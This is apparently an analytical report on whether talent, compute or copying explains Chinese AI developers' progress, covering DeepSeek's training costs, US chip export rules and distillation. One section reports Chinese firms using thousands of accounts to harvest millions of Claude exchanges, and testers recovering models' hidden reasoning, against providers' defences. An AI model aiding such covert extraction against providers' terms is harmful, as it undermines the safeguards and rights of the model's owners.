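V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small networks of which only a few work on each token (a word or part of a word). It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. A standard rule gives the operations needed for pretraining:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used all of its 405 billion parameters on each of 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than 11 times as many. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 and 30.8 million for Llama, also a factor of 11. DeepSeek also trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower links between chips to comply with American rules.

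V3 was a good model for its time. In DeepSeek's own evaluation, published in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it scored just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two hard tests of knowledge and reasoning, although Claude and GPT-4o recalled more facts. But Google researchers had used the mixture of experts in language models years before DeepSeek did, so part of the elevenfold saving reflects Meta's choice of a design that needed more compute.

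DeepSeek's later work on attention is more original. Attention is the part of a model that lets it draw on earlier text. Normally the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek describes a cheaper method called sparse attention. A small component, the indexer, first gives every earlier token a score for its relevance to the new one:

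score = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub> × max(0, q<sub>j</sub> · k)

Here k is a list of numbers describing the earlier token. Each q<sub>j</sub> is a list describing one kind of information that may be relevant to the new token, and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight given to that kind. The product q<sub>j</sub> · k is large when the two lists match, and the formula counts negative products as zero. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and makes the full comparison only with those. At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, that is a 64th of the comparisons otherwise needed. The overall saving is smaller because the indexer still has to score every earlier token, though each score takes little compute.

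DeepSeek added this method to a model it had already trained. It first froze the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which earlier tokens the full attention relied on. Then it trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens, about 6 per cent as many as in V3's original pretraining. The new model did about as well as its predecessor on standard tests, and outside testers found it slightly better on long documents.

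DeepSeek has since gone further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token that V3.2 needs and a tenth of the memory. These savings matter most in serving customers and in reinforcement learning, where models generate long answers, and the chips they free can run experiments. They help DeepSeek catch up only while the leaders have nothing as efficient. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so anyone can copy them. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Z.ai (Zhipu) already has.

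### One run and a whole company

The 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3 cost about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). That figure assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour and covers only the final training run. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions for the Chinese market, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Spread over four years, the server spending is $400 million a year, or about 70 times the cost of V3's final run.

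SemiAnalysis' figure may be much too high for DeepSeek's research alone, because outsiders had to guess the number of chips and the hedge fund used some of them for trading. If V3's final run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax (12 to 23 per cent), DeepSeek's R&D compute would have cost only $24 million to $47 million, which is still more than four times the famous figure for V3's run.

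In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, about a twentieth of V3's run. OpenAI has never published o1's training compute, so these figures don't show that DeepSeek matched o1 with less compute than OpenAI. Going second also helped DeepSeek, which knew that the approach worked because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1.

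### What DeepSeek blamed on a lack of compute

*DeepSeek-V3.2* acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It attributed the gap to "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning less computation during training, and said DeepSeek planned to use more compute for pretraining. Developers have a reason to blame a shortage of chips rather than their own decisions, but the paper also lists weaknesses that more pretraining wouldn't obviously fix. For example, V3.2 used 42,000 tokens per problem in a programming contest, compared with Gemini's 22,000, and scored lower.

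The paper's results on reinforcement learning support both sides of the argument, because DeepSeek needed extra chips to improve its model and engineers who could make those chips useful. DeepSeek had concluded that developers of open models used too little compute for post-training, so it raised its own post-training compute to more than a tenth of the amount it used for pretraining. The model kept improving as the amount grew. But long reinforcement-learning runs tend to become unstable, so the team first had to find several remedies. One was to keep the same "experts" active when the model generated an answer and when it learned from that answer.

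V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about three times as much compute as V3's. It came much closer to Google's best model on knowledge, though it still trailed. This is consistent with the earlier weakness coming from a lack of compute, but DeepSeek changed the design at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* no longer lists compute among the model's limitations and puts the model's reasoning three to six months behind the frontier.

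Engineers couldn't always make up for bad chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek in 2025 to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that DeepSeek delayed the model when the training failed. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they never completed a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. The chips may not explain the whole delay, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also reportedly insisted on taking longer to improve the model.

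### Sixteen to one

Other Chinese developers face the same shortage. The United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours, which doesn't explain how the chips were counted. This matters because many Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. At that share, the ratio would fall to 12 if the original count left out rented chips and they were added, or rise to about 21 if it included them and they were removed.

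The gap in production is wider, with the United States making about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Counting chips instead of computing power would hide most of that difference. Chan reports that Huawei planned to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware gives the speed of a sister chip, the 950DT, as 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with at least 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. If the two Huawei chips are equally fast, the year's planned production would equal about 43,000 Rubins.

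Some of China's compute doesn't appear in any official count. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. If he is right, these developers were less short of compute than they appeared, and their results are weaker evidence of how far talent can replace compute.

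The ratio between countries can also differ from the ratio between companies. By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, converted to annual rates, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. These ratios are close to the national one, though they compare spending in dollars.

Such a ratio can be turned into an expected lag. If a follower's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a 16-fold shortage puts it

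12 × ln(16) ÷ ln(13.5) ≈ 13 months

behind. Ratios of 12 and 21 would give 11 and 14 months, so the uncertainty about rented chips makes little difference. 80,000 Hours also cites a research estimate of 13 months, and puts the actual lag at six and a half. A lag that short corresponds to a fourfold shortage, so the Chinese developers have done as well as if they had four times the compute they really have. Better methods and staff could account for that factor, but so could distillation.

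### Money, customers and chips

Chan argues that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba, one of the richest, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in one year. So Liang's remark about money was probably true of DeepSeek, which is backed by a hedge fund, but not of Chinese developers in general. Even without American chip restrictions, a start-up such as Zhipu could afford only a fraction of what OpenAI buys.

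Chinese developers use some of their scarce chips to serve customers. Lin Junyang said at AGI-Next that his Qwen team at Alibaba used most of its compute this way. The problem was smaller at the start-ups in 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures, serving took 5 per cent of compute spending at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and 21 per cent at MiniMax, compared with 40 per cent at Anthropic. But a successful product can change this quickly. In January 2026 Z.ai rationed new subscriptions to its coding service because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Revenue from customers can pay for more compute, but Chinese developers find it harder to earn enough because they give most of their best models away. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

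Within China, the developers with the most money don't have the best models. Alibaba has far more money than Moonshot or DeepSeek, but in late November 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Intelligence Index. Tom's Hardware reported that users were less impressed by Alibaba's new Qwen 4. This is the best evidence from China for the talent argument. Alibaba had also lost Lin in March. However, Alibaba is a conglomerate and has to divide its chips among many uses, so its Qwen researchers may have had less of a compute advantage over Moonshot's than you'd expect from their budgets.

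### Where the researchers are

More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Many of them now work for American companies. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top group, 47 per cent had first degrees from China, but only 28 per cent worked there, while 42 per cent worked in the United States.

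Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025. China's growing strength therefore comes less from researchers returning than from younger ones who never leave, such as most of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. China has many such graduates, but the chip shortage gives them fewer chances to gain experience with large training runs.

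### The new limits on rented chips

Until November 2026, American rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but let them rent the same chips abroad. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four of their engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model on about 300 rented servers. They carried the training data with them because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

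The US Commerce Department closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (roughly 750 H100s), according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Officials will decide applications case by case, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

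A Chinese developer that could rent only 750 chips could still test many new ideas, but it would struggle to build a leading model from them unless it found chips in China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in under two months. The same run would take five months on 750 chips, and a run with V4-Pro's pretraining compute would take about 15 months if it used the chips as efficiently. Most of the published innovations that Barnett examined needed far less compute.

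Reuters reported the first effects in late November, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. One source blamed the delay partly on American developers' better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could now push the release into early 2027 or later. The rule can't explain much of the delay so far, because it had only just taken effect, though Tom's Hardware attributed the delay to chips alone. Zhipu meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

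Moonshot depends more on rented chips. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. According to the same report, it expects the usual six-month gap between them to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Chinese data centres couldn't make up the difference. If each new model brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed and fall another six months behind every year. That is a worst case, because Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe and may get some licences. The estimate also comes from a person who knows the company's operations, and a Chinese developer has some interest in persuading people that the rules are harmful.

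### Three start-ups that could buy chips

Mistral, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines can legally buy any chip Nvidia sells, so only money and supply have limited them.

| | Mistral | SSI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | April 2023 | June 2024 | February 2025 |
| Money raised | €1.7 billion in its September 2025 round alone | $3 billion by April 2025 | $2 billion in July 2025 |
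| Compute | 3,000 H200s to train Large 3 | Google's own AI chips, rented | Nvidia GB300s; a deal for a gigawatt of newer chips |
| Co-founders lost | None by late 2025 | One of three, to Meta | Four, at least three of them to OpenAI or Meta |
| Latest models | Large 4, October 2026 | None known | Inkling 2 Small and Mini, November 2026 |

Mistral has kept its founders and released models steadily, but it has stayed further from the frontier than the best Chinese developers. It trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on a fifth as many chips as Microsoft had used for MAI-1-preview. Even with Large 4, Mistral was outside Arena's top ten in late November 2026. A shortage of compute would explain this gap, although DeepSeek did better despite export controls. Mistral also makes its money by adapting models for European companies and governments, so leading general benchmarks may matter less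 to it.

SSI offers almost no evidence so far. It had released nothing for outsiders to measure when Sutskever described its research to Patel in November 2025. Investors valued it at $32 billion before it had a product, which shows that talent attracts money. Talent can also leave, as Daniel Gross, SSI's first chief executive, did when he went to Meta in the summer of 2025.

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion per token, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. That training took 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the rule above, slightly more than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The company said Inkling was not the strongest model available. The last phase of training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Axios' *Mira Murati's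 Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion on the strength of its researchers, but it still used data from a Chinese developer that was short of chips.

Inkling 2 Small followed in November with 31 points on the Intelligence Index, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. If that score uses the version of the index introduced in October, the model ties with Grok 4.6 and trails GLM-5.3 by one point. This is impressive for a company less than two years old with about 200 staff that had already lost four co-founders. But Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model later that month, scored more than twice as much. Thinking Machines evidently doesn't think talent is enough, because in March it agreed to deploy a gigawatt of Nvidia's next chips, slightly more than the largest AI data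 centre now operating uses.

### Did talent make up for the chips?

Strong teams with little compute have led on particular tasks. Kimi K3 came first on Arena's test of front-end coding, and a special version of V3.2 reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But in general capability, as measured by the ECI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from an American company with a very large cluster. The closest to an exception is Anthropic, which led the Intelligence Index in late 2026 after ending 2025 with about 70 per cent as much compute as OpenAI. A good team can apparently overcome a gap of that size, but no team is known to have overcome a tenfold one.

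Talent may have made up for missing chips, since Chinese developers were about six months behind instead of 13, and the best of them were not the richest. But people who argue this tend to choose strong teams that came close to the frontier, which leaves out 01.AI and Baichuan, two other well-regarded Chinese start-ups that gave up the race for the largest models in 2025.

The opposite reading is that a shortage of chips has kept the lag from shrinking. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023, and years of clever methods haven't closed it. DeepSeek's researchers blamed a lack of compute for one of their model's main weaknesses, and Moonshot expects to slow down sharply without rented chips. But the lag would also stay steady if Chinese developers mostly copied the leaders and needed about half a year to do so, however many chips they had.

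Both readings can be true if talent determines how far a developer with few chips falls behind, while taking the lead depends on its chips. I find this the most plausible account, but no developer has yet kept its team while gaining ten times the compute, which would test it. The November rule may provide the reverse test by reducing compute for teams that otherwise stay the same. Kimi K4 should give the first indication, but it will be hard to interpret because American developers tightened their safeguards against distillation in the same months, which could also make the model late or disappointing.

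## How much of the followers' progress comes from learning from the leaders?

The best Chinese developers trail the leaders by six or seven months, although their shortage of chips alone would suggest a gap of about 13 months. Talented researchers may be making up for the missing compute, but copying could also explain some of the difference. A developer that trains its model on a rival's answers, or repeats an experiment it knows has worked elsewhere, benefits from the rival's researchers and chips as well as its own. The difference is therefore weaker evidence of the followers' talent if much of it comes from copying.

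### What a sixteenfold shortage should cost

The 13-month lag comes from the formula that converts a compute gap into time. If the leader has k times as much effective compute as the follower, and both grow theirs by a factor of G each year, the follower trails by ln(k) ÷ ln(G) years.

ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress also calculated 13 months from a sixteenfold American advantage that already accounts for the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute estimates that distilling American models saves Chinese companies about 6.5 of those months.

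Those figures imply a G of about 13, close to the 13.5 that follows from the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues cite. Half the lag, 6.5 months, corresponds to the square root of the compute ratio, which is a factor of four. If the Institute is right, distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would.

The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same steady rate. If the Americans multiplied their effective compute by 13 a year and the Chinese by only 8, the Chinese would need 16 months to reach the present American level, and the ratio between them would grow from 16 to 26 within a year. The formula also assumes that the same ratio applies to everything developers do with their chips. The ratio can be similar for final training runs, at least. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-5, a figure it marks as speculative, which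 is about 16 times its estimate of 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later.

The result also depends heavily on G. In an earlier report from the same Institute, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) put the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months. They thought stopping distillation could add about seven more, for a total of 15. A tenfold advantage that produces a 15-month lead implies a G of only about 6. With that G, a sixteenfold shortage would set a developer back about 18 months, and distillation would be equivalent to having three times as much compute. Fist and colleagues attribute the seven months to "a US industry estimate", and American developers have an interest in a high estimate. Anthropic, for example, wants Congress to outlaw large-scale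 distillation.

Finally, the formula assumes that both sides' methods are equally good. By the Institute's figures, 13 months minus 6.5 equals the lag that 80,000 Hours reports, so no difference is left to attribute to talent. If the figures are right, Chinese researchers are on balance as good as American ones at getting capability out of a chip. But ChinaTalk says the Institute calibrated its estimate on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distillation, so the result could easily be off by a few months either way.

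### Replicating what others have discovered

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines three ways for a developer with little compute to become more efficient: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods and training on the leaders' outputs. Each can narrow the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Followers probably have no advantage over leaders in inventing new methods. A shortage of chips does push them to look for ways to use less compute, and they lose less when a risky method ruins a training run, because their runs are smaller. But leaders can test more ideas, pay more for researchers and use whatever the followers publish.

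Replication has sometimes been quick. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2, and used about half as much compute by Epoch AI's rough calculation. The team published on the same day that DeepMind revealed its exact architecture and training methods, so it had achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy without those details.

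Reasoning models spread in a similar way, with several developers releasing their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is true, Anthropic's researchers must already have known nearly everything they needed.

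Sometimes the most valuable thing a follower learns from a leader is that an approach works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. The follower can then put all its effort into that approach, whereas the leader had to divide its effort among several without knowing which would succeed. A leader's success can also show followers what to work on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes an unnamed source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be developing self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. DeepSeek had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. OpenAI could hardly have sold ChatGPT while hiding from rivals that it worked.

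Even so, Epoch AI doubts that replication can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. In that time, the leader's effective compute would nearly double if it were growing 13-fold a year. Epoch AI also cites research on other industries, which found that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when companies in related fields raise their R&D by 10 per cent. If that relation held for a tenfold increase in R&D, the company's market value would grow to 1.6 to 2 times its original level, although market value is a poor proxy for capability.

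Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, but many more leave universities with few chips for companies with many. Hiring probably explains more of Meta's recovery than of DeepSeek's rise, because DeepSeek mostly developed its own researchers. But once one Chinese developer has learned something, researchers who change jobs within China can spread it.

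Suppliers also spread knowledge. ChinaTalk notes that the leaders pay a premium for the newest data sets and reinforcement-learning environments, and that the sellers often offer them to others much more cheaply some months later. A follower willing to wait can buy the same training material and spend the savings on chips.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because a leader has no better model to learn from. The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used answers from its R1 model to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives their percentage scores, as reported by Epoch AI, on AIME (a mathematics contest for American school students), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (hard science questions).

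| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model comes within five points of R1 on MATH but trails it by 22 on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. Epoch AI finds that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. A company that reported only MATH results could make distillation look like a complete substitute for chips.

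These scores don't show how good the Qwen models were before DeepSeek trained them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a study published in July that found one small model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a popular mathematics test after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model.

The evidence is thinner for a wider range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models are also distilled from larger ones. Users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models often do much worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute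 several times smaller but does not close it.

DeepSeek also had unusually good conditions for distillation, because it was distilling its own model and could see all of R1's reasoning. American companies hide much of their models' reasoning from customers.

A shortage of chips limits distillation too. In the table, smaller models learn less from the same teacher, and Fist and colleagues argue that the same would happen to Chinese developers if stricter controls forced them to train smaller models. So the months lost to a lack of chips and the months gained from distillation can't simply be added and subtracted, although the Institute's estimate implies they can. Halving a follower's compute could also reduce what it gains from distillation.

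### What the American companies allege

The dispute is about distilling models without their owners' permission. Developers often distil their own models, or other companies' models with permission. LawAI quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity by Chinese companies. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that all three American companies considered this a breach of their terms of service. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk puts Alibaba's share at 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long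 tasks.

The two totals don't show that distillation grew elevenfold, because they cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. The totals may also omit a lot. Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much those companies collected undetected, or how much of it they used.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the worked examples used to train R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens, so even a third of Lambert's total would be 8 to 21 times as much. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, exaggerates when it argues that a third would exceed those examples "by orders of magnitude". It is still a great deal of material for post-training, but even the full 400 billion tokens would be less than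 3 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

A count of tokens is also a poor measure of how much a model learned. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert writes that most distillation is fairly benign. Developers run a large amount of text through a model to clean up their existing data and keep only a little good training material. Many models could do this. But he thinks data from a model that excels in a particular area can bring very large gains there, and he calls the likely effect of the campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed".

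The companies that allegedly copied the most don't have the best Chinese models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report, and Alibaba for most of those in the second, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above both companies' models in late November. This suggests that copying isn't enough to produce the best Chinese model. However, some of Alibaba's data may have come too late for its latest model, and Moonshot may have collected more than Anthropic detected.

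China denies the American accusations, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation produced their biggest advances. Others in China acknowledge that distillation is common. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts".

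Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, because a model can pick up those names from chatbot answers posted online.

American developers also learn from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that this was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models this way. An American follower that obeys the rules may therefore have to learn from the leaders indirectly, through a Chinese model that may have learned from Claude.

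### Does distillation replace reinforcement learning?

Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. Fist and colleagues argue that distillation lets Chinese companies benefit from this work while using very little compute of their own.

People who train models are more sceptical. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the American company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a "cold start", the examples a model is trained on before reinforcement learning, and says the large gains come afterwards. Lambert similarly thinks a developer needs to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

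Distillation can still save a lot of compute, because a model needs some successes to learn from. If a model solves 1 per cent of a set of hard problems, a thousand attempts produce ten successes. If distilled examples first raise its success rate to 20 per cent, the same thousand attempts produce 200. The developer still has to build the environments and graders and pay for the attempts, but it gets useful results much sooner. Most of the final skill can therefore come from reinforcement learning, as the sceptics say, while distillation still accounts for much of the saving in compute.

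CNAS infers that distillation is valuable because companies put so much effort into it, which would otherwise be "a remarkable strategic error". During its distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. But companies may also choose distillation because the alternative is inconvenient. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Zyphra itself prefers training on models' answers to paying human experts, who are slower and much more expensive, and China has plenty of experts who could write the same material. CNAS thinks China depends more on distillation because its industry for supplying such data is less developed. The two views differ mainly on how quickly Chinese companies could build that industry if they lost access to American models.

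### What the countermeasures may reveal

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences in 2026. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. However, it can only count collection that it detects, and it expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. OpenAI says that testers it asked to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

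Cutting the volume of messages by 90 per cent may reduce what followers learn by less than 90 per cent. Such a cut would leave 18 million of the 180 million messages in Anthropic's September report, more than the total Anthropic reported in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.8 million, over twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small models. But the remaining messages may be much less useful if they no longer contain the model's reasoning. ChinaTalk expects hiding the reasoning to protect mathematics better than coding, where customers have to see most of the work.

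The measures could cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic therefore seems to believe distillation matters, though it would also gain if its cheaper rivals weakened.

If G is 13, an increase in the lag from 6.5 months to the nine that Tom's Hardware mentions would equal a loss of about two-fifths of the followers' effective compute. The limits on rented chips began in the same season, so the upcoming Chinese models will be most informative if they fall further behind mainly in the areas where the alleged distillation was heaviest, such as agentic coding.

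### How much is left for talent?

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how much progress Chinese developers have made with how close they are to the leaders. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain the progress" of Chinese developers, and the Institute's estimate is compatible with that. If Chinese developers would have been 13 months behind without distillation, they would still have built models as good as the American ones of 13 months earlier. Distillation would then explain half of how close they are to the leaders, but much less of their progress since 2023. Anthropic, one of the companies most worried about distillation, credits Chinese developers' talent as well as distillation and loopholes in the chip controls.

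Saif Khan, quoted by Hindustan Times, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate is similar to the Institute's, but the two aren't independent because Khan co-wrote the Institute's earlier report.

According to the Institute's figures, Chinese developers perform as if they had four times their actual compute. The next table shows how much of that advantage other explanations would have to account for, under different estimates of how much comes from learning from the leaders.

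| Efficiency gain from distillation | Months of lag it removes | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 2 |
| 3 times | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 times | 6.5 | 1 (nothing) |
| 6 times | 8.4 | 0.7 |

If distillation only doubles efficiency, something else must double it again. Better researchers could do that, but so could replication, cheaper data or chips missing from the official count. If distillation multiplies efficiency by six, which is the upper limit from Olmo 3, Chinese developers must be using their compute less well than Americans in other respects. Epoch AI's "several times" is too vague for us to choose between these rows.

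Chinese developers may also exceed what their compute would predict by less than release dates suggest. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because the leaders hold finished models back for longer. If the true lag is 8.5 months, Chinese developers perform as if they had 2.6 times their compute, and a threefold gain from distillation would explain that entire difference.

CNAS describes an experiment that could in principle measure how much distillation helps, by training the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. It would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Comparing existing models can't replace this experiment. For example, Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Programming may be easier to distil, but Chinese companies may also have put more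 of their limited resources into it because customers pay for it.

Learning from the leaders also takes talent. OpenAI released o1 to everyone at the same time. DeepSeek reproduced its main advance within months, but Mistral still had not matched it a year later. Copying can explain why followers as a group are close to the frontier, but it does not explain the differences between them well, since they could all observe the same models.

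Distillation is also a poor way to take the lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information attributed the ban to fear of the White House. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, which was that Zhang thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but was unlikely to let ByteDance pull ahead. Epoch AI is slightly more optimistic about followers, because a developer that has caught up needs a smaller discovery of its own to move ahead.

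A slowdown by the leaders would help show how much of the followers' progress comes from copying. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. If the followers instead depend mainly on their own researchers and chips, they should keep advancing at nearly the same speed during the delay and catch up.

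## What changes when AI does more of the research?

Developers used to have to hire people to get more research done. Now they can also run copies of their own models as research agents, which write code, launch experiments and report the results with little supervision. The number of agents a developer can run depends on how many chips it sets aside for them and how much computing each one needs. A developer with more chips and a better private model can therefore run more and better research agents without hiring anyone.

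Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that shows roughly what it costs to have AI do research. Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

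Suppose a leader has 16 times as much compute as a follower, and both use the same share of it to run agents. The leader can then run 16 times as many agents. If its private model also needs only half as much compute to do the same work, the leader has the equivalent of 32 times as many, a bigger advantage over a serious rival than any company could get by hiring good researchers.

### Chips for agents and chips for experiments

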